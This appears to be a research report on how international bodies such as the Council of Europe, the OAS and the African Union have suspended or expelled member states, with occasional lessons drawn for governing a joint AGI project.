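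A harder problem was when the Convention would stop applying to Russia. Under Article 58, a state that leaves the Council also ceases to be a party to the Convention, but the article does not specify when this happens after an expulsion. Leach (2022), writing the day after the decision in *A Time of Reckoning?*, assumed that Russians had already lost their protection. Five days later the European Court of Human Rights (2022) declared that Russia would remain bound until 16 September. The judges seem to have borrowed the six months' notice that Article 58 requires from a state that denounces the Convention. As ECHR Blog (2022) pointed out, they counted it from the Committee's decision rather than from Russia's letter. They gave almost no reasons, and Verfassungsblog's *Russia, the Council of Europe and Article 58(3) ECHR* (2022) considers the result inconsistent with the rules on ending treaties.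 On 23 March the ministers accepted the September date.

### The dispute of 2014 to 2019

The Assembly had punished Russia before. It took away the Russian delegation's vote in April 2000 over the war in Chechnya, and again on 10 April 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. The 2014 decision passed by 145 votes to 21, with 22 abstentions (Interfax, 2014). Russia also lost its places in the Assembly's leading bodies and on its election observation missions. But the Assembly did not annul the delegation's credentials, the annual confirmation that entitles a country's parliamentarians to sit. Members argued in PACE's *Reconsideration on substantive grounds of the previously ratified credentials* (2014) that annulment would make dialogue impossible and that they could better hold Russia to account face to face.

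There was not much dialogue. The Assembly renewed the sanctions in January 2015, by 160 votes to 42 with 11 abstentions, and Russia did not submit credentials from 2016 to 2018. Russia kept its seat in the Committee of Ministers throughout, so the sanctions affected its role in only one of the organisation's two main bodies.

Russia then stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year. On 30 June 2017 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told the Secretary General that payments would not resume until the delegation had all its rights back, according to Agence Europe's *Russia announces that it is suspending its contribution to the budget*. Late payers owed simple interest of only 0.5% a month for the first six months, according to a Council of Europe document on contributions (2019). On a full year of Russia's contributions, that is about €165,000 a month. The Assembly's report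 called the resulting budget position "unprecedented" (PACE (2019)).

Article 9 of the Statute allows the Committee to suspend a member that doesn't pay. In 1994 the ministers agreed to use it after two years of arrears, a point Russia would have reached in the summer of 2019. Russia warned that it might leave the Council if it did not have its rights back by the end of June, according to PISM's *Uncertain Future of the Council of Europe Sanctions on Russia* (2019), an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute. France and Germany helped to broker a deal, which OSW (2019), another Polish research centre, describes as an informal agreement that Russia would pay its arrears once it had its rights back.

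The Assembly did its part in one week in June 2019. It first changed its rules so that a challenge to credentials could no longer take away members' rights to vote, speak and be represented. The change passed by 118 votes to 62, with 10 abstentions (Strasbourg Observers, 2019). Two days later members accepted the Russian delegation by 116 votes to 62, with 15 abstentions, and rejected amendments that would have kept some sanctions (Ukrinform, *PACE ratifies credentials of Russian delegation*). Once the delegation's rights were restored, Russia's prime minister ordered payment of the fees for 2017 and 2018, TASS reported. Seven delegations, including Georgia's, protested that the Council was losing the trust of the people it was supposed to protect.

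In return, the Assembly asked Russia to free 24 captured Ukrainian sailors, cooperate over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 and stop abuses against gay people in Chechnya. Russia released the sailors that September, and the Assembly cited this as a sign of progress when it accepted the delegation again in January 2020. But Moscow and Kyiv had negotiated the release directly as part of a prisoner exchange, so the Assembly deserves little of the credit. Russia kept Crimea, and in February 2021 it refused the Strasbourg court's demand to release the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

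Russia had good reason to conclude that the Council needed its money and membership more than it wanted to punish the annexation. Supporters of the deal within the Council thought they had protected Russian applicants, who had about 12,000 cases before the Court at the time. That was a serious argument, but the deal also gave Russia permanent leverage, because Russia could respond to any sanction by threatening to leave again.

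The Council's ministers and Assembly also learned to act together. In 2020 they agreed on a joint procedure for members in serious breach. They did not use it in 2022, but the ministers consulted the Assembly before each major step. By then Russia's threat to leave no longer worked, because it could not frighten governments that wanted Russia out. A joint AGI project could face the problem the Council had in 2017 if one member supplied much of its money, chips or electricity. Taking away that member's vote while still relying on its contributions would give it a reason to retaliate.

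### What the removal cost, and who paid

Russia lost its representatives, its judge and its membership of several smaller bodies. The Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)3 on legal and financial consequences of the cessation of membership* (2022) lists these bodies, including the Venice Commission, which advises on constitutions, and a fund for European films. Russia remained a party to Council treaties that are open to non-members, though in 2025 it withdrew from one of them, the convention under which inspectors visit prisons to prevent torture.

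The Council lost Russia's €34 million contribution for 2022, and the other members had to cover the gap. Expulsion also reduced what Russia legally owed, because Article 7 would have made it liable for the whole year, while the resolution charged it only up to 16 March, or roughly €7 million. The difference may not have mattered in practice, because Pyotr Tolstoy, a deputy in the Russian parliament, had already said that Russia did not plan to pay (Rubryka's *Russia is leaving the Council of Europe, a State Duma deputy says* (2022)).

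People in Russia lost more from the removal than their government did. About 18,000 cases against Russia were pending at the end of February 2022, more than against any other member. The Court can still decide those cases and new ones about events before 16 September 2022, but not cases about later events. Leach, who had spent years bringing cases over Chechnya, quotes the Russian lawyer Karinna Moskalenko calling the loss "a punishment for ordinary people, not for the government". Russian human rights defenders had warned of this in 2018.

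How much they lost depends on what the Court was still achieving. Russia had yet to carry out 90% of the leading judgments against it from the previous ten years, according to a monitoring group that Leach cites. Leading judgments expose new or systemic problems, so these were the rulings most likely to help people other than the applicant. But Russia often paid individual compensation, and a ruling gave victims an official finding that Russian courts had denied them. When Russia left, its foreign ministry promised to respect earlier judgments that did not contradict the Russian constitution, according to Interfax's *Russian Foreign Ministry* (2022). In June 2022 the Russian parliament passed a law under which the authorities would ignore any judgment that took effect after 15 March.

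The Court has continued to rule on cases against Russia without its cooperation. In July 2025 it held Russia responsible for killings, torture and other abuses in Ukraine since 2014, and for the destruction of flight MH17. The ruling is legally binding on Russia because the Convention still covers what a state did before it left. A joint AGI project's treaty could include similar lasting duties, but Russia's example suggests that an expelled state will ignore them unless the other members can enforce them.

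Suspension had already taken away Russia's seats. Expulsion added the stigma of being the first state the Council had ever thrown out, but it also ended Russia's duty to pay and its citizens' access to the Court. The Committee's decision on 16 March probably made little difference to applicants, because Russia had announced on 15 March that it was leaving and intended to denounce the Convention too, which would have taken six months. The ministers made the more important choice earlier, when they opened the way to expulsion, though Russia may already have been on its way out by then.

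There is no sign that any of this affected the war. On 1 March 2022, while Russia was still a member, the Court ordered it to stop attacking civilians and civilian buildings. On 9 March a Russian air strike hit a maternity and children's hospital in Mariupol. Russia was willing to accept the loss of its foreign reserves and much of its trade with Europe, so it was not going to stop the war to keep its seat in the Council. Removing Russia did make it easier for the other members to help Ukraine, and the Council has since set up a register of war damage and agreed with Ukraine to create a tribunal for the crime of aggression. But suspension alone would have kept Russia's diplomats out of the Council's meetings.

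### Greece, Turkey and the members that stayed

The Council had come close to expelling a member once before, after army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case under the Convention. In November 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined complaints before they could go to the Court, found that the regime had used torture. On 12 December, as the Committee of Ministers met to decide what to do, the Greek foreign minister announced that Greece was leaving.

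The ministers handled Greece's withdrawal announcement very differently from Russia's. They accepted that Greece would stop taking part and dropped the suspension procedure that same day. Because Greece had given notice in December, it formally remained a member until the end of 1970, although the Convention stopped binding it that June. Greece rejoined in November 1974, four months after the regime collapsed over its disastrous intervention in Cyprus. Isolation may have weakened the regime a little, but Cyprus explains its fall much better.

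Other members did worse than Greece but faced a weaker response. The Committee did not use Article 8 when Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, when the Turkish army took power in 1980, or when Russia fought Georgia in 2008.

Turkey's current dispute with the Council concerns Osman Kavala, a businessman and supporter of civil society groups, whom police arrested in 2017. In 2019 the Court ruled that Turkey had detained him to silence him and called for his immediate release, but Turkey kept him in prison. On 2 February 2022, three weeks before it suspended Russia, the Committee of Ministers asked the Court whether Turkey had failed to carry out the judgment, a step it had taken only once before, against Azerbaijan. In April a Turkish court sentenced Kavala to life in prison. In July the Court found that Turkey had breached its duty to comply.

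The Convention then returns the case to the ministers to consider "measures", without saying which. They have pressed Turkey with repeated resolutions but did not start the Article 8 procedure, and Kavala was still in prison in 2025. His case is narrower than an invasion, and Turkey still carries out many other judgments. It is also a NATO ally that hosts millions of refugees. It had more than 20,000 cases pending at the Court at the end of 2024, more than any other member, so expelling it would repeat the Russian applicants' loss on a larger scale. The earlier case against Azerbaijan went better, because its courts freed the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov in 2018, while the Court was still considering the ministers' request.

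The Assembly has returned to challenging credentials. In January 2024, four months after Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh by force, it voted 76 to 10, with 4 abstentions, to refuse the Azerbaijani delegation. The 2019 rule change protected delegates' rights to vote and speak but still let the Assembly turn away a whole delegation. In January 2025, after a disputed election and a violent crackdown on protests in Georgia, the Assembly accepted the Georgian delegation but withheld some lesser rights and called for a new election. The Georgians walked out the same day. Neither delegation sat in the Assembly for the rest of 2025. Both countries remained members of the Council, so their citizens could still go to the Court.

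### Two other votes against an invader

The League of Nations acted even faster than the Council of Europe when it expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939, two weeks after the Soviet attack on Finland. Under the League's Covenant, every other state represented on its Council had to agree. Only seven voted in favour, three of which had joined the Council the day before. Others, including China, Greece and Yugoslavia, abstained, but the League did not let abstentions block the decision. By then its members had little to lose from the expulsion. Japan, Germany and Italy had already withdrawn, Britain and France were at war with Germany, and the League had few benefits left to withhold. The Soviet Union went on fighting until March 1940, when Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory.

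Russia's suspension from the UN Human Rights Council took longer and divided governments more than its removal from the Council of Europe. The General Assembly can suspend a Human Rights Council member for "gross and systematic violations of human rights" by two thirds of the members present and voting. It voted 93 to 24 to suspend Russia on 7 April 2022, after Russian troops had left the bodies of hundreds of civilians in the town of Bucha. Five weeks earlier, 141 states had voted to condemn the invasion, 48 more than supported this limited penalty.

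| | League of Nations, 1939 | Council of Europe, February 2022 | UN Human Rights Council, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Expulsion | Suspension | Suspension |
| Days after the invasion | 14 | 1 | 42 |
| Majority needed | All other Council members represented | Two thirds of votes cast and a majority of members | Two thirds of those present and voting |
| For | 7 | 42 | 93 |
| Against | 0 | 2 | 24 |

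Russia responded by immediately giving up its seat on the Human Rights Council, then tried to win it back in October 2023. In a secret ballot for two eastern European seats, it received 83 votes, behind Bulgaria with 160 and Albania with 123.

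## What did excluding Cuba from the Organization of American States achieve?

The Organization of American States (OAS) is the main political forum of the western hemisphere. Twenty Latin American countries and the United States founded it in 1948. In January 1962 their foreign ministers met at Punta del Este, Uruguay, and excluded Fidel Castro's government. Castro had taken power in Cuba three years earlier and had declared himself a Marxist-Leninist in December 1961. The OAS lifted the exclusion in 2009, when Cuba's Communist Party was still in power, but Cuba declined to return.

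The exclusion plainly failed to change the Cuban government, but Washington's stated aims were more modest. *La exclusión de la Cuba revolucionaria de la OEA, 1959-1962* (Feijoo Sánchez, 2025) quotes a State Department paper, written for Congress during the meeting, that listed those aims as isolating Castro and strengthening the other governments' resistance to subversion.

### How the United States got its fourteen votes

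The ministers met under the Rio Treaty, the hemisphere's defence pact of 1947, which required a two-thirds majority. The OAS had 21 members and Cuba still had its vote, so the United States needed 14 votes, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

On 4 December 1961 the OAS Council had agreed to call the meeting with exactly 14 votes in favor. Cuba and Mexico voted against, and Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile and Ecuador abstained. The United States therefore could not lose a single supporter at the meeting, and it doubted two of them. Uruguay's governing council was divided, and American officials considered Haiti unreliable.

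The Kennedy administration also faced pressure from Congress. In May 1961 the House of Representatives had voted 404 to 2 for a resolution urging OAS sanctions on Cuba. American diplomats reminded Latin American ministers that a weak result might turn Congress and the American public against the Alliance for Progress, Kennedy's aid programme for the region.

The United States first wanted every member to break off relations with Cuba and join an economic boycott. It dropped both demands and settled for exclusion, according to *The Issues at Punta del Este* (Fenwick, 1962), an editorial in the American Journal of International Law. The ministers voted on each measure separately, so governments could condemn Cuba without agreeing to exclude it.

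| Measure, January 1962 | For | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring Cuba's government incompatible with the inter-American system | 20 | 0 |
| Excluding it from the Inter-American Defense Board | 20 | 0 |
| Suspending the arms trade with Cuba | 16 | 4 |
| Excluding it from the inter-American system | 14 | 6 |

Only Cuba voted against the exclusion. Mexico abstained, as did the five countries that had abstained in December. In his *Telegram From Secretary of State Rusk to the Department of State*, Rusk reported that Uruguay had supplied the fourteenth vote and that all six countries that abstained had privately blamed severe problems at home. He believed all of them except Argentina, but he may have been wrong to doubt it. During the conference, an Argentine admiral had told an American diplomat that the armed forces would overthrow President Arturo Frondizi if he abstained. They did so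 two months later, although the immediate cause was an election that his Peronist opponents had won.

Haiti changed sides, and its official explanation is hard to believe. In a statement attached to the OAS's *Acta Final* (1962), its delegation said that the debates had convinced it that communists were abusing the principle of non-intervention, and that it had no other motive. But Guatemala had threatened to close its legation in Haiti over the issue, and Arthus, in *Le prix de l’ostracisme de Cuba de l’OEA en 1962*, found archival evidence that the United States had put pressure on some delegations and used money to win others. By most accounts, the United States promised aid to Haiti's dictator, François Duvalier, including help with a new airport.

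Feijoo Sánchez, who worked largely from State Department files, describes a patient negotiation without ultimatums. Both accounts may be right, because Washington needed good relations with Brazil and Argentina whatever they did, but could be rougher with a small, poor country whose vote it had to have.

### Could the OAS exclude a member at all?

The OAS Charter of 1948 had no clause on suspension or expulsion, although its drafters had examples in the League of Nations Covenant and the UN Charter. An early draft made the rights of membership depend on members fulfilling their obligations in good faith, but the final text left that wording out.

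Mexico and Ecuador concluded that the members would have to amend the Charter before they could exclude Cuba. Amending it would have taken a special conference and ratification by two thirds of the members, and the exclusion would then have needed another conference.

The majority argued that Cuba's government was incompatible with membership. Members had accepted certain principles when they joined, including representative democracy and the rejection of alliances that brought outside powers into the hemisphere. Cuba had accepted Soviet military aid, and an OAS committee had found that its ties to the communist bloc left it unable to carry out its treaty obligations. The ministers reasoned that a state rejecting the duties of membership could not claim the rights. They even declared that Cuba's government had "voluntarily" placed itself outside the system, which presented the exclusion as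 Cuba's own choice.

Fenwick thought the exclusion was defensible. Seven years before the Vienna Convention set out its rule on material breach, he argued that one member's breach could release the others from their obligations to it if a large enough majority agreed. He thought two thirds was appropriate because amending the Charter required the same majority. The Honduran delegation said that if there was any legal doubt, it had resolved it in favour of defending democracy.

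Opponents appealed to the principle of non-intervention, which the Charter also protected and which Latin American governments valued as a defence against the United States. The Charter gave each state the right to develop its own political and economic life, and opponents thought this included its government's ideology. The majority replied, in a separate resolution that got much broader support, that a state uses its self-determination when it takes on obligations, so asking it to honour them is not interference. This argument works for obligations that Cuba had clearly accepted, such as holding free elections, but it is weaker as a justification for banning an ideology, since the Charter did not mention Marxism-Leninism.

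The use of the Rio Treaty was also doubtful. Its Article 6 applied only if something had affected a state's territory, sovereignty or political independence. *Punta del Este*, an article in the Mexican journal Foro Internacional, argued that the list of triggers was exhaustive and that Cuba's case fit none of them. Even where Article 6 applied, the treaty's listed sanctions, which ranged from breaking off diplomatic relations to armed force, did not include loss of OAS membership.

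In March 1962 Cuba asked the UN Security Council to seek an opinion on the exclusion from the International Court of Justice. The United States opposed the request and the Council voted it down. According to Council records, Cuba's delegate asked why a government so sure of its legal position would object to consulting the Court.

The doubts help to explain why the ministers excluded "the present Government of Cuba" and left Cuba itself a member. Fenwick read this as close to a suspension, which could end once the reasons for it no longer applied. He was right in legal terms, though people usually call it an expulsion.

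But the ministers did not say how Cuba's exclusion from the OAS would end, so nobody had a duty to review it, and it outlasted the Cold War by almost two decades. By contrast, the same meeting excluded Cuba from the Inter-American Defense Board, which drew up joint military plans, only until two thirds of the OAS Council decided that Cuba's participation would do no harm. It also gave the Council a similar power to lift the arms embargo.

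The Defense Board decision was also the easiest to justify. A government that was accepting weapons from the Soviet Union should not have been helping to plan the hemisphere's defence against it, and even the six abstainers agreed. The founders of a joint AGI project could similarly set one rule for removing a member from the bodies that handle sensitive material and a stricter one for removing it from the project.

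### What changed for Cuba

Three days after the meeting ended, Kennedy announced an embargo on almost all trade with Cuba and cited the OAS decisions in support, although the ministers had suspended only the arms trade. The OAS vote helped him justify the embargo politically, but he hardly needed it, since the United States had been acting against Cuba on its own since 1960 and had organised the failed Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961 without asking the OAS. An American progress report held by the National Security Archive lists the exclusion as already accomplished.

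The exclusion itself isolated Cuba only a little further, because thirteen American states had broken off relations before the meeting. The foreign ministers took a tougher decision on 26 July 1964, after Venezuela had complained of a Cuban arms cache on its territory. They found Cuba guilty of aggression and told all members to end diplomatic relations and most trade. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records a vote of 15 to 4. Uruguay, which had cast the fourteenth vote for exclusion in 1962, was among the four against. But by then the military had overthrown the governments of Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador, which had all abstained at Punta del Este, and the new regimes were hostile to Cuba. Only Mexico refused to break off relations.

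Cuba was already in the Soviet camp before the exclusion, so the exclusion did not drive it there. Trade with the Soviet Union had grown quickly from late 1960, and Castro had proclaimed the revolution socialist in April 1961. The exclusion may have strengthened the alliance, however. Cuba's president, Osvaldo Dorticós, said at Punta del Este that the exclusion was meant to prepare the ground for another invasion, and fear of an invasion was one reason Cuba accepted Soviet nuclear missiles in 1962. The Bay of Pigs invasion must have contributed far more to that fear than the exclusion did.

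In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, the OAS Council backed a US naval blockade within a day of its announcement. Cuba's absence from the meeting was useful, but Cuba had no veto and would have lost the vote anyway.

Isolating Cuba within the Americas was also less effective than it looked, because Cuba could get oil and weapons from the Soviet Union and sell its sugar there. The isolation weakened from 1970 as Salvador Allende's Chile and the newly independent Caribbean states pushed for change. In 1975 the OAS let each member resume relations with Cuba, and most Latin American countries had done so by the late 1980s, according to the Wilson Center's *Cuba and the OAS*. Cuba remained excluded from the OAS, but by then the exclusion kept it out of little else.

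### Lifting the exclusion in 2009

The OAS General Assembly met in June 2009 in San Pedro Sula, Honduras, whose president, Manuel Zelaya, wanted to bring Cuba back. Common Dreams reported that delegates argued for two days over at least three drafts before agreeing by consensus. The first paragraph of the OAS's *Resolution on Cuba* (2009) ended the exclusion. The second made Cuba's participation depend on a dialogue, held at Cuba's request and in line with the "practices, purposes, and principles of the OAS".

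That second paragraph made agreement possible because each side could describe it differently. Ecuador's foreign minister praised the decision for having no conditions, while the American delegate, Thomas Shannon, stressed the principles. In practice the condition was demanding, because by 2009 those principles included a democracy clause that Cuba's one-party state could not have met.

Cuba never asked for the dialogue. President Raúl Castro had already said that the OAS "should disappear". The Wilson Center's account suggests another reason, that rejoining would have required Cuba to accept, at least on paper, commitments on elections and human rights. Cuba had also learned to do without membership. It attended the 2015 Summit of the Americas in Panama without rejoining the OAS, which helps to organise this gathering of heads of government.

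Cuba's seat in the OAS was still empty at the start of 2026, and by then Cuba was also being excluded from the Summits of the Americas again. The United States left Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela out of the 2022 summit in Los Angeles. The Dominican Republic decided not to invite the same three countries to the next summit, planned for December 2025, and then postponed the meeting.

### Was Cuba punished for dictatorship or for its ally?

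Critics say that the OAS excluded Cuba for siding with the Soviet Union and used democracy as a pretext. The evidence from 1962 strongly supports them. The dictatorships of Alfredo Stroessner in Paraguay, the Somoza family in Nicaragua and Duvalier in Haiti all kept their seats and voted to exclude Cuba. Without their votes, the motion would have had 11. Feijoo Sánchez notes that the six abstainers were all democracies.

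Rusk told the meeting that the United States objected only to Cuba's role in Soviet subversion, not to its internal organisation. The ministers merely recommended that undemocratic governments hold free elections, and named none of them. Cuba had also kept its seat under Fulgencio Batista, the dictator whom Castro overthrew.

The best counterexample is the Dominican Republic. In August 1960 the OAS imposed diplomatic and trade sanctions on Rafael Trujillo's right-wing dictatorship. But it did so because Trujillo's officials had helped in an attempt to murder Venezuela's president, and the Dominican Republic kept its seat. The United States came to support the sanctions partly because it hoped Latin American governments would then support action against Cuba.

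Cuba's alignment with the communist bloc could have been a defensible reason for exclusion on its own. The Rio Treaty was a military alliance, and any alliance has grounds to shut out a government that is arming itself with an adversary's help. The mistake was to combine that reason with an appeal to democracy, a standard that several of the voting governments did not meet themselves. *Cuba y la OEA* (López Levy, 2009) calls the exclusion a counterproductive way to write the democratic norm into the institution. Governments that later opposed democracy sanctions could point to Cuba and ask who would be next.

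### The democratic clause and its first test

The OAS got an explicit power to suspend members only after the Cold War. The Washington Protocol, adopted in 1992 and in force since 1997, added what is now Article 9 of the Charter. It lets two thirds of all members suspend a state whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force, once diplomacy has failed. The clause would not have applied to Castro, because the government he overthrew was a dictatorship. It also did not cover a president who dismantled democracy from within, as Peru's Alberto Fujimori had done when he closed Congress in 1992.

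After Fujimori fell, Peru proposed something broader, and the members adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in Lima on 11 September 2001. Under the Charter, an unconstitutional "interruption" of the democratic order is an obstacle to taking part in the OAS, and so is an unconstitutional "alteration" that seriously damages that order. But the article on suspension mentions only interruption, which leaves room to argue that slow backsliding can bring criticism and diplomacy but not suspension. Suspension still requires the votes of two thirds of the members, and the suspended state must keep meeting its human rights obligations.

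Honduras became the first test, less than four weeks after hosting the vote on Cuba. On 28 June 2009 soldiers seized Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. The new rulers announced that they were leaving the OAS, which disregarded this because it did not recognise them. On 4 July all 33 other active members voted to suspend Honduras.

Suspending Honduras did not put Zelaya back in office. The coup government held out until the scheduled November election, and the winner, Porfirio Lobo, took over in January 2010. But the suspension gave Lobo a reason to settle with Zelaya, since many governments in the region would not deal with Honduras until Zelaya could come home safely. Zelaya returned in May 2011, and the OAS readmitted Honduras days later by 32 votes to 1, with Ecuador against.

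### Venezuela and Nicaragua left first

The whole OAS had united against a sudden coup, but its members were divided over the slow destruction of democracy in Venezuela. In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Court, which was loyal to President Nicolás Maduro, briefly took over the powers of the elected legislature. When the OAS called a meeting of foreign ministers to discuss the crisis, Maduro's government gave the two years' notice the Charter requires for withdrawal.

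In June 2018 the OAS General Assembly voted 19 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to declare Maduro's re-election illegitimate and threaten Venezuela with suspension. Suspending it would have taken 24 votes. Several of the abstainers were small Caribbean states that had bought Venezuelan oil on easy terms for years.

The majority then avoided the threshold by replacing Maduro's delegation without a vote on suspension. In April 2019, shortly before Venezuela's withdrawal was due to take effect, 18 members voted to accept a representative of the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, who claimed to be interim president, as the country's delegate. The new delegate represented a government that did not control the country, and the seat fell vacant when the opposition dissolved that government at the end of 2022.

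Nicaragua's president, Daniel Ortega, had his main rivals arrested before the election of November 2021. The OAS General Assembly declared that the election had no democratic legitimacy. Twenty-five members voted in favour, one more than a suspension would have needed. A week later Nicaragua gave notice that it would leave the OAS, and it left in November 2023. The OAS never voted on suspending it during those two years.

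Ortega took Nicaragua out of the OAS, but the country is still bound by the American Convention on Human Rights, which is a separate treaty. In April 2024 the Inter-American Court ruled against his government in a case that indigenous and Afro-descendant communities had brought over a planned canal.

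## Does suspension change a government's behaviour, and whom does it spare?

The suspensions on record are a poor sample for judging whether suspension works, because they are the cases where the threat had already failed. *The Punishment Phase* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2014) points out that if the threat works, members stay in line and nobody has to carry it out. Judged only by actual suspensions, the measure looks close to useless. Cuba's government outlasted a 47-year exclusion, Russia went on with its war after the Council of Europe expelled it, and Honduras held its election on a date set before the coup.

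In that paper they counted states as suspended even if they still had to pay their dues, and they defined political backsliding broadly, to include coups, undemocratic elections, racial discrimination, government violence and states of emergency. They reported 95 suspensions since the Second World War, of which 53 (56%) followed backsliding. Their current total, which runs to 2022, is only slightly higher at 101, but they now attribute almost 70% of cases to backsliding, so they have probably reclassified some of them. Grundsfeld, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, counts 96 suspensions by regional organisations alone between 1990 and 2022. The two totals almost certainly use different counting rules, which is a reason to distrust any precise success rate.

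### What happens to a suspended state

It is hard to separate the effect of a suspension from the effect of whatever caused it. When soldiers depose a president, investors leave and donors cut aid whether or not anyone suspends the country, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute all of that to the suspension. Comparing suspended backsliders with backsliders that kept their seats would be better, but organisations don't choose whom to suspend at random. The 2014 paper found that they tend to suspend the worst offenders, who are probably harder to influence, and weaker states, which are probably easier. The first tendency would make suspension look less effective than it is and the second more effective, and there is no obvious way to know which bias is larger.

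The clearest findings concern reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that after a state leaves an organisation, whether by choice or not, political risk firms are more likely to downgrade it, other states are less likely to sign treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. They tested these effects most directly for withdrawal. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), they also looked for material losses, using economic organisations because these make up more than half of the total and are easier to compare, and found that the losses were limited on average. They suggest that governments tend to leave when they have little to lose, and that they find substitutes for what they give up.

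These are associations, and I would expect them to be weaker evidence for suspension than for withdrawal.

 A firm that downgrades a country after a coup and a suspension may simply be reacting to the coup.

A suspension can also prompt others to act. The Arab League suspended Libya in February 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, and in March it asked the UN Security Council for a no-fly zone. The Council authorised force five days later, and Western governments relied heavily on the League's request to justify it. After the African Union suspended Madagascar over the army-backed seizure of power in 2009, the United States withdrew the country's duty-free access to the American market. Thousands of textile workers lost their jobs as a result. Losing that access probably hurt the country more than the suspension itself, though the United States could have withdrawn it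 without the Union's example.

A suspended government usually tries to shift attention at home from its own conduct to the organisation's. Vabulas told an interviewer that Russia did this when it left the Council of Europe (Khan, in *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*). She also said that around 80% of Africans in surveys want their countries to stay in international courts and organisations, because they have nowhere else to turn. So the public may not believe the government, but under a junta it has few ways to act on its doubts.

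A state's return does not show that suspension worked. The Commonwealth, a group made up mostly of former British colonies, suspended Nigeria in 1995 after its military rulers hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and other activists, and readmitted it in 1999 when civilians took over. The sudden death of the dictator, Sani Abacha, in 1998 had made that change possible. The Commonwealth also readmitted Fiji in 2001 and Pakistan in 2004, then suspended Fiji again after another coup in 2006 and Pakistan again in 2007. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in 2014 that previously suspended states were more likely to be suspended again, which they attribute to organisations reusing a tool that has worked before. It could equally mean that the first suspension did not make another coup less likely.

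### Which backsliders keep their seats

A rule in an organisation's founding treaty does very little to determine whether it suspends members for backsliding. Of 229 charters that two researchers examined in 2014, 77 provided for suspension, but only 18 also mentioned democracy, human rights or the rule of law. Just five of those 18 organisations had ever suspended a member for backsliding, while others had done so without a relevant clause.

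*Credible Commitments?* (2019), by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, asks why organisations that profess democratic commitments suspend some backsliders but not others. Using data from 1980 to 2010, it finds that members protect geopolitically important states, above all those with large oil reserves. Their later work, summarised by Good Authority, adds that richer states and allies of regional powers are also less likely to be suspended, and that organisations with more democracies among their members are more likely to suspend backsliders. The 2014 paper also tested whether American allies were protected, and found an effect in that direction that was not statistically significant.

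The finding about oil has two possible explanations. Members may spare an oil producer because they need its exports, as several Caribbean governments did when the OAS considered Venezuela, which would be favouritism. Or they may spare it because a government with oil revenue can ignore them and suspending it would achieve nothing, which would be a sensible judgement about what will work. A statistical link between oil and leniency can't distinguish the two.

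The 2019 article found fewer suspensions where an organisation's voting rules or size gave more governments a chance to block one. A rough calculation shows how the two interact. If each member other than the accused independently has a 90% chance of supporting a suspension, all 26 others in an organisation of 27 would agree only about 6.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 26), although a two-thirds majority would be almost certain. In an organisation of ten, all nine others would agree about 39% of the time. Real governments often vote in blocs, which makes unanimity more likely than this, but the accused can also offer a friendly government something in return for blocking the decision.

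In *Who Is Punished?* (2010), the political scientist Daniela Donno studied how regional organisations in Latin America and the postcommunist countries responded to election misconduct. She too found that they were less likely to act against geopolitically important countries. Another obstacle was doubt about what had happened, since a government can more plausibly deny rigging an election than sending tanks to the presidential palace. Where election observers were present, organisations were more likely to respond, and the observers' reports influenced which penalty the organisations chose. Some of this effect may arise because observers go where outsiders already care about the result. Still, this is one of the few findings here that treaty drafters could use, because they can provide for independent inspectors but can't change a country's geopolitical importance.

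Organisations can reach opposite decisions about the same event. In 2004 the Caribbean Community suspended Haiti after the fall of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide, who said he had been kidnapped, and let it back in after the 2006 election. The OAS did not suspend Haiti. In 2022 thirteen organisations acted against Russia, while many others kept it as a full member. Burmester and von Borzyskowski note in *Explaining Variation in the Exclusion of Russia from International Organizations* that researchers have studied Russia's exclusion much less than the economic sanctions against it.

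### Coups in Africa

The African Union comes closest to automatic suspension. A declaration that African leaders adopted in Lomé in 2000 calls for suspension immediately after a coup and gives the new rulers up to six months to restore constitutional order. The Union's 15-member Peace and Security Council still has to decide, but it often does so within days. The Union suspended four countries between 2000 and 2007 and ten between 2008 and 2013. Since 2020 it has dealt with another wave of coups.

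| Country | Takeover | Position in the African Union at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2020 and May 2021 | Suspended |
| Guinea | September 2021 | Suspended; coup leader elected president in December 2025 |
| Sudan | October 2021 | Suspended; civil war since April 2023 |
| Burkina Faso | January and September 2022 | Suspended |
| Niger | July 2023 | Suspended |
| Gabon | August 2023 | Readmitted in April 2025 |
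| Madagascar | October 2025 | Suspended |
| Guinea-Bissau | November 2025 | Suspended |

Chad is missing from the table. When President Idriss Déby died in April 2021, a military council under his son Mahamat took over and dissolved parliament, contrary to the constitution. The Peace and Security Council did not suspend Chad. Its army was important to the fight against jihadist groups across the region, and the head of the Union's Commission was a former Chadian foreign minister. Zimbabwe also kept its seat in 2017, after the army put Robert Mugabe under house arrest and he resigned.

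The Union has little to withhold beyond a seat at meetings, but ECOWAS, the West African bloc, can do economic damage. In January 2022, after the junta from Mali's second coup proposed to stay in power for several more years, ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and halted most trade. Together with the region's monetary union, it also froze the state's accounts at the central bank that Mali shares with its neighbours. Mali missed debt payments, but large crowds in the capital rallied behind the junta. ECOWAS lifted the measures that July in return for a promise of elections by February 2024, but the junta then postponed the elections indefinitely.

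ECOWAS went further in Niger in July 2023, giving the officers who had overthrown President Mohamed Bazoum one week to reinstate him or face possible military action. It also imposed economic sanctions, and Nigeria cut off the electricity Niger relied on. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. ECOWAS did not attack, and it dropped most of its sanctions in February 2024 while Bazoum was still in detention.

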